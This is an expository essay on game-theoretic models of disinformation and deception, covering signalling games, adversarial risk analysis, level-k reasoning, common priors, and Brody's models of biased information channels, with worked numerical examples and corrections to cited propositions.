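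Huang and Zhu call a plan *pooling* if every type makes the same move, so that an observer learns nothing, and *separating* if each type makes a different move, which reveals the type. They also analyse multi-stage intrusions, in which attackers may give up early gains to stay hidden until they reach their real target. To find an equilibrium, they guess what each side believes at each stage, work out the best plans backwards from the last stage, update the beliefs forwards from the first, and repeat until nothing changes. If this process never settles, they conclude that no equilibrium exists. That seems too strong, because a search can keep oscillating around an equilibrium without reaching it, as trial and error did in the launch-and-defend game.

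A defender's moves can reveal her information too. If a government debunks only after an alarming survey, for example, its debunking reveals that the survey was alarming. In *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026), a defender knows which of several assets is real, while an attacker knows only how likely each is to be real and watches where she sends her resources. If she always protects the real asset, he identifies it after one observation and goes to it, which gives her a payoff of −20.6, compared with −16.68 in equilibrium. But an attacker who ignores her moves and goes to the asset that seemed most likely at the start also makes a mistake, because she can then protect the real asset openly and improve her payoff to −16.

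### Shaping what the opponent believes

A defender can influence what an opponent learns by choosing what to let him see. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, Willie Kouam and Stefan Rass study a defender who hides a few detectors in a computer network. She leaks clues about where they are, such as configuration traces, so that the intruder forms the beliefs she wants. The paper is not about disinformation, but it describes a rare case in which a defender chooses her own second-order estimate.

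Kouam and Rass model that estimate as a *Dirichlet distribution*, which is a probability distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one. Its parameters work like counts of past sightings. If the clues amount to three sightings of a detector at one place and one at each of three others, the intruder's belief averages 1/2 for the first place and 1/6 for each of the rest. Doubling all the counts keeps these averages and narrows the distribution. The defender then picks the placement x that solves

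min over x of E_{p∼Dir(α)} [ V(π*(p), x) ],

where p is the intruder's belief, π*(p) is the route he prefers if he holds it, and V is his chance of reaching his target on that route when the detectors are really at x. No formula gives this average, so she simulates many intruders with beliefs drawn from the distribution. By the bound in the paper, 738 simulated intruders are enough to estimate V for one placement to within 0.05 with 95 per cent probability.

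In a small example, an intruder can take one of two short routes to the target, one through point B and the other through point C, each with an 80 per cent chance of success. A longer route through D and E has a 35 per cent chance. The defender has one detector. If the intruder sees where it is, he takes the short route that avoids it and succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

If he has to rely on clues, he takes whichever short route he thinks is less likely to have the detector. (The worked example in the paper has this the wrong way round.) The defender should therefore leak hints about B and put the detector at C. The following figures come from applying the model to three sets of clues:

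| Clues, as sightings at B, C, D, E | Chance that he avoids B and meets the detector at C | His chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 | 0.10 |
| 6, 2, 2, 2 | 0.94 | 0.05 |

The last two rows have the same average belief. The defender does better in the last row because she is more certain about what the intruder thinks.

Kouam and Rass prove that a defender who plans for the intruder's uncertain beliefs never does worse, on average, than one who plans as if he saw everything. The proof assumes that his beliefs follow the distribution she uses, so it does not cover an intruder who suspects that she planted the clues. If he does the opposite of what they suggest, he avoids the detector every time. If both sides understand the situation, the clues carry no information, each side picks B or C at random, and he succeeds with probability 0.40. Misleading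 clues can lower that probability only if the intruder believes them.

They also tested the approach on three realistic networks. In a warehouse robot's network, most routes ran through a few bottlenecks, and the defender's best plan was the same whether the intruder saw everything, something or nothing. In a larger network with 33 points and no bottleneck, the best plan depended on the intruder's beliefs. With five protected points, the optimal plans cut his chance of success to 0.09, compared with 0.275 when the defender guarded only the shortest path. Both results assume detectors that never fail. For a government facing a disinformation campaign, this suggests trying to influence the attacker's beliefs only if he has several good ways to reach the public, and that protecting a platform matters far more than influencing his beliefs if every route runs through it.

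A deception plan also depends on how reliably the opponent acts on his beliefs. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) plans decoys against attackers who are more likely to choose better targets but do not always do so. A parameter λ sets how reliable they are, and as λ grows without limit they become the perfect optimisers of the standard model. In 144 scenarios in which the defender had misjudged her opponent, planning for these imperfect attackers improved her results by 46 to 175 per cent compared with planning for a perfect one.

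### The price of moving an opponent's beliefs

In the probing game, the change in the defender's belief after a probe lowered a confident attacker's payoff by an average of 0.05. Babichenko calculates this kind of loss for games in which both sides act continuously and every action changes what the other learns. His games are *linear-quadratic*, meaning that actions push some quantity up or down in proportion to their size, and penalties grow with the square of the effort and of the distance from a player's goal. They are not about disinformation either, though the quantity could represent something like the reach of a false story.

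In Babichenko's two-player example, one player wants a quantity to be near +1 and the other wants it near −1. Neither sees it directly, but each gets a private, noisy reading of fixed accuracy. If the first player pushes the quantity up, the second player's reading rises, so he revises his estimate and pushes back. The first player should allow for this response, which adds a term to her calculation. Babichenko calls this term the *information wedge*, and it is the value to the first player of a small change in what her opponent believes.

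The wedge makes the best rule for using information depend on how accurate the readings are, because accuracy determines how fast the opponent reacts. In standard problems of this type, a player with a poorer reading follows the same rule as one with a perfect reading, but applies it to a less accurate estimate.

Babichenko's numerical results suggest that trying to influence beliefs can be very wasteful. Both players do better if they pool their readings, but the gain is about ten times larger when their goals conflict than when they share a goal. He attributes the difference to the effort of manipulating each other's beliefs. He also divides a fixed amount of accuracy between two players, one of whom incurs four times the other's penalty for moving the quantity. Both do best when the player with the smaller penalty gets all the accuracy. The other player then has little to react to, and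 both put less effort into cancelling each other out.

A government could not apply this directly, because it has little reason to pool its data with a hostile state, and the figures come from a few chosen parameter values. Babichenko proves a more useful result, that the wedge vanishes if a player's actions don't affect what the opponent observes. An attacker therefore has a motive to distort a government's picture of a campaign only if the government relies on evidence he can influence, such as trending topics or reports from accounts he may control. Random-sample surveys would remove most of that motive, unless the campaign itself changes the answers people give.

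## What should a defender do when the two sides share no common prior?

A health ministry facing a possible foreign disinformation campaign wants to know whether to pay for debunking. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a reliable forecast only if both sides share a common prior, and hostile governments try to hide what they believe. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) proposed a method, intended for counterterrorism and business competition, that advises only one side. The defender treats the attacker's move as an uncertain event and forecasts it by working through the decision as the attacker might see it.

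Ejaz, Joshi and Joe (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions*, place adversarial risk analysis between two older methods, ordinary decision theory and Bayesian games. It lets the defender treat the opponent as strategic, which ordinary decision theory does not, without the shared knowledge that Bayesian games require. She relies on her own beliefs about him instead.

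### Forecasting the attacker's choice

The defender starts with her own side of the problem. She writes down her utility u_D(d, a, s) for each defence d, attack a and outcome s, and her probability p_D(s | d, a) for each outcome. Her expected utility from a pair of moves is

ψ_D(d, a) = Σ_s u_D(d, a, s) × p_D(s | d, a).

If π_D(a) is her forecast of the attacker's move, her best defence is the d that maximises

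Σ_a ψ_D(d, a) × π_D(a).

The forecast is the difficult part. To get it, she assumes that he also maximises expected utility. His choice then depends on his utility u_A, his probabilities p_A and his own forecast π_A(d) of what she will do. She knows none of these for certain, so she puts a probability distribution on each. The resulting *random utilities* and *random probabilities* carry capital letters: U_A, P_A and Π_A. A computer draws one version of all three, finds the action a that maximises

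Σ_d [ Σ_s u_A(d, a, s) × p_A(s | d, a) ] × π_A(d),

and repeats this K times. Her forecast π_D(a) is the share of the K draws in which a came out best. In other words, she imagines a crowd of attackers who fit what she knows and counts how many would launch. The result is advice to her and no equilibrium, since nothing requires the attacker to have guessed her choice correctly.

*Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling* (Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues) gives practical ways for a defender to express her uncertainty about the attacker as probability distributions. For the probability he assigns to a yes-or-no event, she can use a uniform distribution around her best guess, or a beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1) with a given mean and variance. For his utility, she can list his goals and put a distribution on their weights.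 In one example, the attacker sees the defence before he acts. He values a successful attack at 1, a failed one at 0 and not attacking at u, which lies between 0 and 1, so he attacks if he thinks his chance of success exceeds u. The defender thinks u is probably low, with a mean of one third. She thinks he estimates his chance of success at somewhere between 0.5 and 1 without a defence, and between 0.1 and 0.4 with one. Of a million simulated attackers, 92 per cent attack an undefended target and 43 per cent attack a defended one.

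If a defender thinks the attacker has information like her own, one suggestion is to use her own estimate as the best guess of his. That guess can overshoot. In the signal game, a defender who put the probability at 0.70 expected an equally well-informed attacker to put it at only 0.53 on average, because he might not have seen the same signal.

### The launch-and-defend game without an equilibrium

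In the launch-and-defend game, a launch costs the attacker 0.3 and gains him 1 if it succeeds, and defence halves the chance of success. Suppose the defender believes that the attacker thinks she is equally likely to defend or not. She then expects him to put his overall chance of success at 0.75q_A and to launch if this exceeds 0.3, that is, if q_A is above 0.4.

She doesn't know q_A. If she thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere within a spread w of her best guess m, her forecast is the share of that range above 0.4:

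forecast of a launch = 1/2 + (m − 0.4)/(2w),

provided that 0.4 lies inside the range. As before, she defends if this forecast times her own estimate q_D exceeds 0.2.

| Best guess of q_A | Spread | Forecast of a launch | Her own estimate, q_D | Forecast at which she defends | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.6 | above 0.33 | does nothing |
| 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.6 | above 0.33 | defends |
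| 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.3 | above 0.67 | defends |
| 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.3 | above 0.67 | does nothing |

More doubt moves the defender's forecast of a launch towards one half, so a launch seems more likely to her if she expected the attacker to hold back and less likely if she expected him to launch. She defends only when the forecast is above a threshold. If her q_D is above 0.4, the threshold is below one half, so more doubt can make her start defending but never stop. If her q_D is below 0.4, the threshold is above one half, so more doubt can only make her stop. Both defenders in the table switch at a spread of 0.15. In the equilibrium of the same game, doubt also led to more defence where launches are rare and less where they are common, but there the attacker adjusted to her doubt, and here he doesn't know about it.

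The rule holds for any symmetric distribution that simply gets wider, but it fails when the range reaches 0 or 1. A defender who considers every q_A from 0 to 1 equally likely should put the probability of a launch at 0.6, because 60 per cent of that range lies above the cutoff.

Doubt about what the attacker wants has much the same effect. In the first row of the table, if the value he places on a successful campaign could be anything from 0.6 to 1.4 instead of exactly 1, the forecast rises from 0.25 to 0.30, because some attackers with modest estimates now care enough to launch.

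The coin toss is unnecessary if the attacker can see the defence before he chooses. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, show that adversarial risk analysis then gives the defender the same advice as a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Her simulated attackers correspond to Harsanyi's types, and her distribution over them corresponds to the prior. When the two sides move simultaneously, the two approaches can give different advice, because the attacker also has to forecast what she will do.

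### Where to stop the recursion

To improve on the coin toss, the defender has to solve her own problem as the attacker sees it. She needs distributions for his beliefs about her utilities, her probabilities and her forecast of him. Modelling his beliefs about that forecast raises the same difficulty one level deeper.

*Level-k reasoning* stops the chain of reasoning about the opponent's reasoning at a chosen depth. A level-0 player doesn't strategise. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player the best reply to a level-1 opponent, and so on. The attacker who treats defence as a coin toss is a level-1 attacker, and the defender who forecasts his behaviour is a level-2 defender. Banks and colleagues add that, outside highly structured games such as chess, people in experiments rarely go beyond level 2.

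A level-0 attacker needs no model of his mind, only a record. If he has launched x_1 times and held back x_0 times, the forecast of a launch is

(α_1 + x_1) / (α_1 + x_1 + α_0 + x_0),

where α_1 and α_0 are imaginary earlier sightings that stand for her prior opinion. With one of each, and three launches in eight past opportunities, the forecast is 4/10.

The usual advice is to keep adding levels of belief until the defender has no information about the next one, then give that level a *non-informative* distribution, which favours no answer over another. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* does this for an intruder who knows nothing about the defences, by assuming he considers every placement of detectors equally likely. With only two actions, such a distribution is a coin toss.

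Assuming that the attacker considers all of the defender's options equally likely is not fully neutral, because the result depends on how many options are listed. Suppose the defender can either debunk or warn the public in advance, and each halves the attack's chance of success. With these two options and the option of not defending, the attacker expects some defence with probability two thirds rather than one half, and his cutoff rises from 0.40 to 0.45. If she thinks his estimate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.15 and 0.55, her forecast of the probability of attack falls from 0.375 to 0.25, and a defender with q_D = 0.6 no longer defends.

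The defender can assume that the attacker treats her decision as a coin toss, or she can treat his forecast of it as unknown. If she thinks the probability he gives to defence could be anything from 0 to 1, her forecast in the third row of the table falls from 0.75 to 0.64, and she does nothing. This second version seems closer to the intended method, since Π_A is meant to be a random probability.

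Rios, Rios Insua and Banks, who created the method, met the same problem in an auction. In *One-Sided Decision Support for Competitive Bidding*, they advise Daphne, who values an object at 100 and makes one sealed bid against Apollo. She thinks he values it at between 60 and 90. They stop after a few levels of reasoning about what each bidder expects of the other, because most people would find the deeper quantities very hard to interpret. They replace the deeper levels with a rule of thumb for the bid Apollo expects from her, with some error around it, and her best bid is then 30.6. They also work out the case where she has no idea what he expects. Apollo then does best to bid half of what the object is worth to him, and by this reasoning her best bid is about 44. So the second way of ending the recursion raises her bid by almost half.

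### When the levels disagree

Going deeper does not have to bring the forecasts closer together. Suppose both sides believe that q_A lies between 0.25 and 0.65 and q_D between 0.3 and 0.7, and start from a defender who tosses a coin:

| Level | Who is reasoning | Expects the other side to act with probability | Acts with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | attacker | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 2 | defender | 0.625 | 0.95 |
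| 3 | attacker | 0.95 | 0.196 |
| 4 | defender | 0.196 | 0 |
| 5 | attacker | 0 | 0.875 |
| 6 | defender | 0.875 | 1 |
| 7 | attacker | 1 | 0.125 |

A defender with q_D = 0.5 should defend at level 2, do nothing at level 4 and defend again at level 6. The pattern never settles because each side wants to do the opposite of what the other expects. The objection that the stopping level is arbitrary is therefore serious in a game like this.

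The defender can treat the attacker's level as another unknown. If she gives probability r to level 1 and 1 − r to level 3, her forecast is 0.625r + 0.196(1 − r). With q_D = 0.5 she should defend if this exceeds 0.4, which happens when r is above about 0.48. She therefore only needs to judge whether a level-1 attacker is roughly as likely as a level-3 one.

The defender can then update r after seeing what the attacker does. Suppose r starts at 0.5 and each campaign has its own q_A. If he launches, r rises to 0.76 and her forecast for the next campaign rises from 0.41 to 0.52. If he holds back, r falls to 0.32 and her forecast falls to 0.33, so she stops defending.

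*Adversarial Graph Traversal* (Banks, Ceyhan and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of learning on a simulated convoy. Its commander crosses a city grid of 36 intersections, incurring a penalty for each road and earning a reward at each new intersection. At every step an insurgent can cut the reward at one neighbouring intersection by 30 per cent. A simple insurgent cuts the best reward. A cleverer one expects her to avoid that intersection and usually cuts the second best. The commander doesn't know the true rewards, so a disappointing one may mean sabotage or a bad guess of her own. She allows for both when she updates her probability that the insurgent is the simple kind.

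Across 100 random networks, facing an opponent reduced the defender's average reward from about 70 to between 30 and 40. She recovered nearly 5 points by accounting for him, a modest gain, and lost about as much when she accounted for an opponent who did not exist. The simulated insurgent was always one of the two kinds she considered, so the experiment doesn't show how she would do against someone who reasons in another way.

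*Reinforcement Learning under Threats* (2018) offers another remedy, for software that learns by trial and error against an opponent. It limits the depth of reasoning to what the decision maker can compute and adds random error that may grow with each level. If the level-3 attacker in the launch-and-defend game allows a 20 per cent chance that the defender he imagines chooses at random, the forecast probability of a launch at that level rises from 0.196 to 0.309. The forecasts at different levels still differ, but by less.

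### The argument with Harsanyi

The dispute over one-sided advice is older than adversarial risk analysis. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, treated probability as a person's own degree of belief. On this view a player needs only his beliefs about what the others will do, and should choose whatever is best given those beliefs. *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* summarises their case as the claim that no norm of Bayesian rationality prescribes how to forecast other players. Whether an opponent is rational is a question of fact, as is what he wants. Rational players may therefore not reach a Nash equilibrium.

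Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that this throws away important information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He added that game theory can help them form reasonable expectations even when they don't expect complete rationality from each other.

The launch-and-defend game gives some idea of what that information is worth. With the ranges above, an attacker whose estimate is below 0.3 holds back and one whose estimate is above 0.6 launches, whatever he expects of the defender. His rationality alone therefore puts the probability of a launch between 0.125 and 0.875. Suppose he also knows that she is rational. Every defender in the range would defend if she expected 0.875 and none would if she expected 0.125, so he still can't rule out either response. Repeating the argument doesn't narrow the range, and the values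 in the table of levels swing between the same limits. Besides mutual rationality, the equilibrium figure of 0.474 requires each side to predict the other's plan correctly.

Kadane and Larkey's position seems stronger for a single clash between governments with little experience of each other, while Harsanyi's is stronger for old adversaries. Banks and colleagues note in the 2020 overview that if all players forecast from the full record of each other's moves, their behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium under suitable conditions. The overview also allows the two positions to be combined. For example, a defender who gives equal probability to an attacker in equilibrium, a level-0 attacker who tosses a coin and a level-1 attacker would forecast a launch with probability (0.474 + 0.5 + 0.625)/3, or 0.53.

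### Is a common prior reasonable?

The equilibrium also needs a common prior, or at least shared knowledge of the ranges from which the estimates come. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accepted that people have personal utilities but not personal probabilities. In Leonard Savage's standard theory of rational choice, each decision maker has their own utilities and probabilities. *Bayesian Game Theorists and Non-Bayesian Players* goes further and argues that the priors in such games are mathematical artefacts, not beliefs that any player holds.

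Hanson (2001), however, argues in *Why Common Priors* that two Bayesians must have the same prior if they believe that whatever gave them their priors was just as likely to have assigned them the other way round. Someone who knowingly keeps a different prior must therefore think that the two priors arose in different ways. Rival governments could easily think this, each trusting its own analysts and believing that the other's are misled by their own propaganda.

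Without a common prior, some predictions are still impossible. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* makes this point about games in general. In this game, the attacker's rationality keeps the probability of a launch between 0.125 and 0.875.

It is also surprisingly hard to tell from what people believe whether they share a prior. Suppose the defender gives a campaign a two-thirds chance of taking hold, the attacker gives it one third, and each is certain of the other's figure. That looks like a clear case of different priors. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, shows how to reproduce such beliefs with a common one. Take eight equally likely situations. The campaign would take hold in T1 to T4 and fail in F1 to F4, and each side learns only which of its own groups contains the true situation:

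| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | T1, T2, F1 (estimates 2/3) | T3, T4, F2 (estimates 2/3) | F3, F4 (estimates 0) |
| Attacker | T1, F1, F2 (estimates 1/3) | T2, F3, F4 (estimates 1/3) | T3, T4 (estimates 1) |

If the true situation is T1, the defender considers T1, T2 and F1 possible, and the attacker's estimate is one third in all of them. The attacker considers T1, F1 and F2 possible, and the defender's estimate is two thirds in all of them. The match fails at the next level, because the defender can't rule out T2, where the attacker would suspect that she was in her third group and certain the campaign would fail. With more situations, the match fails only at a higher level. Lipman proves that, in finite models, a common prior can reproduce any finite number of levels of belief, provided the players agree about what is possible.

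If a defender stops at level 2 or 3, the beliefs she has written down are consistent with a common prior, but no expert advice about those levels could confirm one, because the assumption concerns the infinitely many levels above them. Adversarial risk analysis does not use those higher levels, though it depends heavily on what she puts in their place.

### Can anyone supply the inputs?

The remaining objection is that the defender has to estimate the goals and beliefs of an attacker who is hiding them. By the count in the overview, if the attacker has a fixed guess about the defender, she needs five inputs to forecast him: her utility and probabilities, and his utility, probabilities and forecast. Each further level replaces the last forecast with three new inputs, so level 2 takes seven. Banks and colleagues concede that every version takes significant effort.

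Ríos Insua and colleagues argue in their expert-judgement paper that several small questions are easier to answer than one large one. They compared having experts state the probability of an attack directly with having them supply the parts for a computer to combine. When they assumed very little knowledge in both cases, the variance of the forecast was about 0.056 for the direct answer and 0.00002 for the combined one.

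This comparison doesn't support their conclusion. They kept the distributions for the parts fixed and repeated only the simulation, with 10,000 draws each time. A forecast of two thirds based on 10,000 draws has a variance of 0.00002 from random sampling alone, so that figure measures the precision of the simulation, not whether the experts chose good distributions. They left the behavioural experiments that could test the experts' choices for later.

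A better reply is that rough inputs are often good enough. In the same paper, a company can connect to a site by a safe route that costs €150,000, by a cheap and risky one, or by the risky one with a security key that costs €50,000. The simulated criminal attacks the risky route with probability 0.66 without the key and 0.23 with it, and the company should buy the key. Using the paper's expected utilities, the key remains better than the safe route until the forecast of 0.23 rises above about 0.79. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (2009), Rios, Rios Insua and Banks give an example with two types of attacker, one who can analyse the defender's problem and one whose reasoning the defender can't follow. One defence has an expected utility of 77 and the other 15, so the defender's forecast could be quite far off without changing the choice.

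The launch-and-defend game has no such margin, but some errors in it do little harm. A defender with q_D = 0.6 who thinks the spread is 0.1 when it should be 0.2 does nothing and loses an extra 0.0125 on average. Mistaking the attacker's level adds about four times as much to her loss. With q_D = 0.5, she loses an extra 0.051 if she defends against a level-3 attacker whom she took for level 1, and 0.056 if she makes the opposite mistake. A ministry with limited time for interviews should therefore ask its experts how the foreign state decides on campaigns, and whether it tries to anticipate the response, before asking how sure they are of its estimate.

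## What changes when the contest is over the public's own beliefs?

The games so far treat a campaign's success as a chance event whose probability the two sides can only estimate. In practice, success depends on what people come to believe. *A game of information*, by the mathematician Dorje Brody, includes the public in the game. Two players send noisy signals about a yes-or-no question, the public updates its view by Bayes' rule, and each player wants the public on his side on a fixed future date.

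Suppose a health ministry wants people to conclude that a new vaccine is safe, and a foreign state wants them to conclude that it is dangerous.

### The contest without lies

The public initially believes the vaccine is safe with probability p. Over a period of length T, each side's channel carries a signal about the truth mixed with noise, such as honest rumours. The ministry chooses a signal strength σ_A and the state chooses σ_B, both between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's choice. The strength determines how clearly the channel points to the truth, but neither side can choose which way it points.

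The noise in the two channels has a correlation ρ. If ρ is close to 1, the same rumours blur both channels, and if it is 0, the noises are unrelated. A rational public can merge the two channels into one without losing anything, and the merged channel has strength

σ = √[(σ_A² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B + σ_B²) / (1 − ρ²)].

The ministry wins if the public ends up giving safety a probability above one half. Its chance of winning is

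p × Φ(d₊) + (1 − p) × Φ(d₋), where d± = [ln(p/(1 − p)) ± σ²T/2] / (σ√T)

and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Φ(d₊) is the ministry's chance of winning if the vaccine really is safe, and Φ(d₋) is its chance if the vaccine is dangerous.

The players' choices affect this chance only through σ. Suppose the ministry starts slightly ahead. If the public learns nothing, it stays at p and the ministry is certain to win. If the public learns a great deal, it finds out the truth, and the ministry's chance falls to p. So the leading side wants σ to be as small as possible and the trailing side wants it as large as possible. The paper gives three solutions, depending on the correlation:

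| Correlation of the noises | Leading side sends at | Trailing side sends at | Merged strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/√(1 − ρ²) |
| 0 to 0.71 | ρ | 1 | 1 |
| 0.71 to 1 | 1/(2ρ) | 0 with probability 1 − 1/(2ρ²), otherwise 1 | 1/(2ρ√(1 − ρ²)) |

In this model, a side that wants an ignorant public has reason to send a signal, because a silent channel still carries noise. If ρ is 0.5 and the ministry sends no signal, people hear pure rumour on its channel. Some of that rumour also blurs the state's channel, so they can partly subtract it, and the merged strength rises from 1 to 1.15. If the ministry sends a signal of strength exactly ρ, its channel is useless both as evidence and as a record of the noise, and the merged strength stays at 1.

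At ρ = 0.8, the leading side sends at strength 1/1.6 = 0.625. The trailing side is silent with probability 1 − 1/1.28 ≈ 0.22 and otherwise sends at full strength. The merged strength is 1.04 in both cases, so the trailing side is indifferent between them.

This last solution fails if the players care about winning. The paper derives it by assuming that the leading side minimises the average of σ, but the chance of winning isn't proportional to σ. Take p = 0.51 and T = 1, with an opponent who is silent 22 per cent of the time. A leader who sends at 0.625 wins with probability 0.52. A leader who sends nothing wins with probability 0.62 overall, because victory is certain when the opponent is silent and has probability 0.51 otherwise. The trailing side would do better to send at full strength every time, which limits the leader's chance of winning to at most 0.518. The other two solutions still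 hold, because they involve no averaging and the leader's chance of winning always falls as σ rises.

### Adding a hidden bias

In the second half of the paper, the foreign state can also lie. It adds a bias to its channel at a constant rate μ, between −1 and 1, where a positive μ pushes people towards "dangerous". The ministry knows that there is a bias but not how large it is. The public suspects nothing and goes on applying Bayes' rule as if the channel were honest. The bias changes the ministry's chance of winning by subtracting

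(σ_B − ρσ_A) × μT / (1 − ρ²)

from the numerators of both d₊ and d₋. With p = 0.51, T = 1, unrelated noises and both sides at full strength, a full bias cuts the ministry's chance from 0.51 to 0.30.

The bracket in this expression is negative if the noises are positively correlated and σ_B is less than ρσ_A, and a lie meant to alarm people then reassures them instead. *How fake news can turn against its spreader* (Brody and Yuasa, 2025) explains why. Suppose the ministry's channel is strong, the state's is weak, and the state adds a large bias. People see an alarming message on a channel that normally tells them little, so they attribute it to noise. Since the same noise affects both channels, they expect the ministry's channel to look alarming too. When it doesn't, they conclude that the truth must be even more reassuring than the ministry's figures suggest.

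Their main example has five possible answers, numbered 1 to 5. The biased source has strength 0.25 and a bias of 1 towards the higher numbers, and the correlation is 0.5. Their formula gives the distance by which the bias shifts the answer that the combined evidence points to:

| Strength of the honest source | Shift caused by the bias |
|---|---|
| people hear only the biased source | +4.0 |
| 0.25 | +2.0 |
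| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.29 |
| 1.00 | −0.31 |

In simulations with 100,000 draws of the noise for each strength of the honest source, the public's average beliefs followed the same pattern. The reversal is much smaller than the harm the lie does when people hear it alone. Most of the benefit comes from raising the honest source's strength to 0.5, where the lie has no effect.

Brody and Yuasa conclude that a clear, strong message works better than putting effort into denials. This advice doesn't help people who hear only the biased source. It also depends on the noises being positively correlated, which no single source can arrange. Brody and Yuasa believe positive correlation is typical, and likely for audiences of public broadcasters, who hear both sides through one channel, but they say they have no empirical evidence for it. With many sources, the result depends on the correlations between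 all of them, which Brody and Yuasa expect to be hard to estimate.

An attacker who understands the reversal can also exploit it. In *A game of information*, the attacker's best bias has the same sign as σ_B − ρσ_A, so if the ministry's signal is strong enough to reverse his lies, he should lie in the opposite direction. Suppose ρ = 0.8, p = 0.51 and T = 1, with the ministry at full strength and the state's channel carrying no true information. Without bias, the ministry wins with probability 0.51. This rises to 0.85 if the state spreads alarm and falls to 0.17 if it spreads false reassurance. A ministry that relies on reversal is therefore assuming that the attacker doesn't know the correlation or hasn't thought about it.

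An attacker can also push too hard when there are more than two answers, which Brody and Yuasa call the *overshoot effect*. Suppose five parties stand from left to right with equal support, and the fourth spreads disinformation to move voters to the right. With a single source of strength 0.5, the fourth party's support peaks at 31 per cent, when the fifth party already has 41 per cent. Any further push only helps the fifth party. Their real-world example is the British Conservatives before the 2024 election, whose warnings about migration may have sent voters to Reform UK, though Brody and Yuasa call this evidence anecdotal.

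### Should the honest side ever keep quiet?

According to Proposition 2(i) of *A game of information*, whenever ρ is negative, the attacker should send at full strength with full bias and the honest side should send nothing. A government that followed this advice would leave the attacker unopposed. We can check the proposition with the formulas above by comparing a silent ministry with one at full strength, for ρ = −0.1, p = 0.51, T = 1, μ = 1 and an attacker at full strength.

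| | Ministry silent, σ_A = 0 | Ministry at full strength, σ_A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Merged strength, σ | √(1/0.99) = 1.005 | √(2.2/0.99) = 1.491 |
| Amount the bias subtracts | 1/0.99 = 1.010 | 1.1/0.99 = 1.111 |
| d₊ | (0.040 + 0.505 − 1.010)/1.005 = −0.463 | (0.040 + 1.111 − 1.111)/1.491 = 0.027 |
| d₋ | (0.040 − 0.505 − 1.010)/1.005 = −1.468 | (0.040 − 1.111 − 1.111)/1.491 = −1.464 |
| Chance of winning if the vaccine is safe | 0.322 | 0.511 |
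| Chance of winning if it is dangerous | 0.071 | 0.072 |
| Overall chance of winning | 0.199 | 0.296 |

The ministry wins about 20 per cent of the time if it is silent and 30 per cent of the time if it speaks, so the proposition fails here. Speaking helps the ministry a great deal if the vaccine is safe and doesn't hurt it if the vaccine is unsafe. The attacker's best reply to a ministry at full strength is still full strength and full bias, so both sides are at full strength in this example's equilibrium.

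The error seems to come from an identity in the proof for how far the bias shifts the merged signal. For a ministry at full strength, the identity gives a shift of 1.11, while the paper's earlier formula gives 0.75. The two agree when the ministry is silent. The identity therefore wrongly implies that the ministry strengthens the lie by speaking, when speaking dilutes the lie.

The proposition also implies an implausible jump. In the paper's solution, the honest side is at full strength when the correlation is exactly zero and silent when it is just below zero, although the chance of winning changes smoothly between the two.

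A side with a large lead can still do better by staying silent. With p = 0.9 and everything else unchanged, the ministry wins with probability 0.93 if it is silent and 0.89 if it speaks. The lie is too weak to overturn such a lead, and any extra information, even if honest, gives the public a chance to change its mind. The choice therefore depends on the size of the lead as well as the sign of the correlation.

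### The Bayesian is the public

Both players know p, T and the correlation, so neither has a private estimate that the other must guess. The unknown μ is a hidden move rather than a hidden belief. Only the public updates by Bayes' rule, and its model is wrong because it assigns zero probability to a lie.

Brody and Meier (2018), in *How to model fake news*, distinguish three kinds of voter. Some don't suspect that any of their information is false. Some know that false items may be circulating but not when they appeared, and some know exactly which items are false and ignore them. In their simulations, just knowing that fake news may be circulating greatly limits its effect. Brody's *Mathematical Politics* (2025) makes the stronger claim that knowing the statistical distribution of the disinformation almost eliminates its effect. Brody and Yuasa therefore think that fact-checkers' overall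 statistics, which the public rarely sees, are worth more than their verdicts on particular stories.

Suppose people hear a single channel of strength 1 for one unit of time, and an unbiased message would leave them at even odds. A full bias of 1 moves an unsuspecting public to a 73 per cent belief that the vaccine is dangerous. Now suppose people know that the bias varies between attackers, roughly following a normal distribution with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3. They subtract 0.8 from the message and treat the remaining uncertainty as extra noise, so the same bias of 1 moves them only to 55 per cent.

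Uncertainty about a constant bias also doesn't average out over time, as ordinary noise does. However long people listen to this channel, they can never learn more from it than they would from an honest channel in about 11 units of time (1/0.3²).

A modeller who wants to turn this into a Bayesian game of the kind Harsanyi described needs a reason for μ to vary. If every attacker could lie freely up to the same limit, they would all lie up to that limit, and a public that understood this would subtract the whole bias. So the attacker needs a private type, such as how large a bias he can produce, and the public and the ministry need a prior over those types. The public's updating rule must also match what the types actually do, and each type must choose its best lie given that rule.

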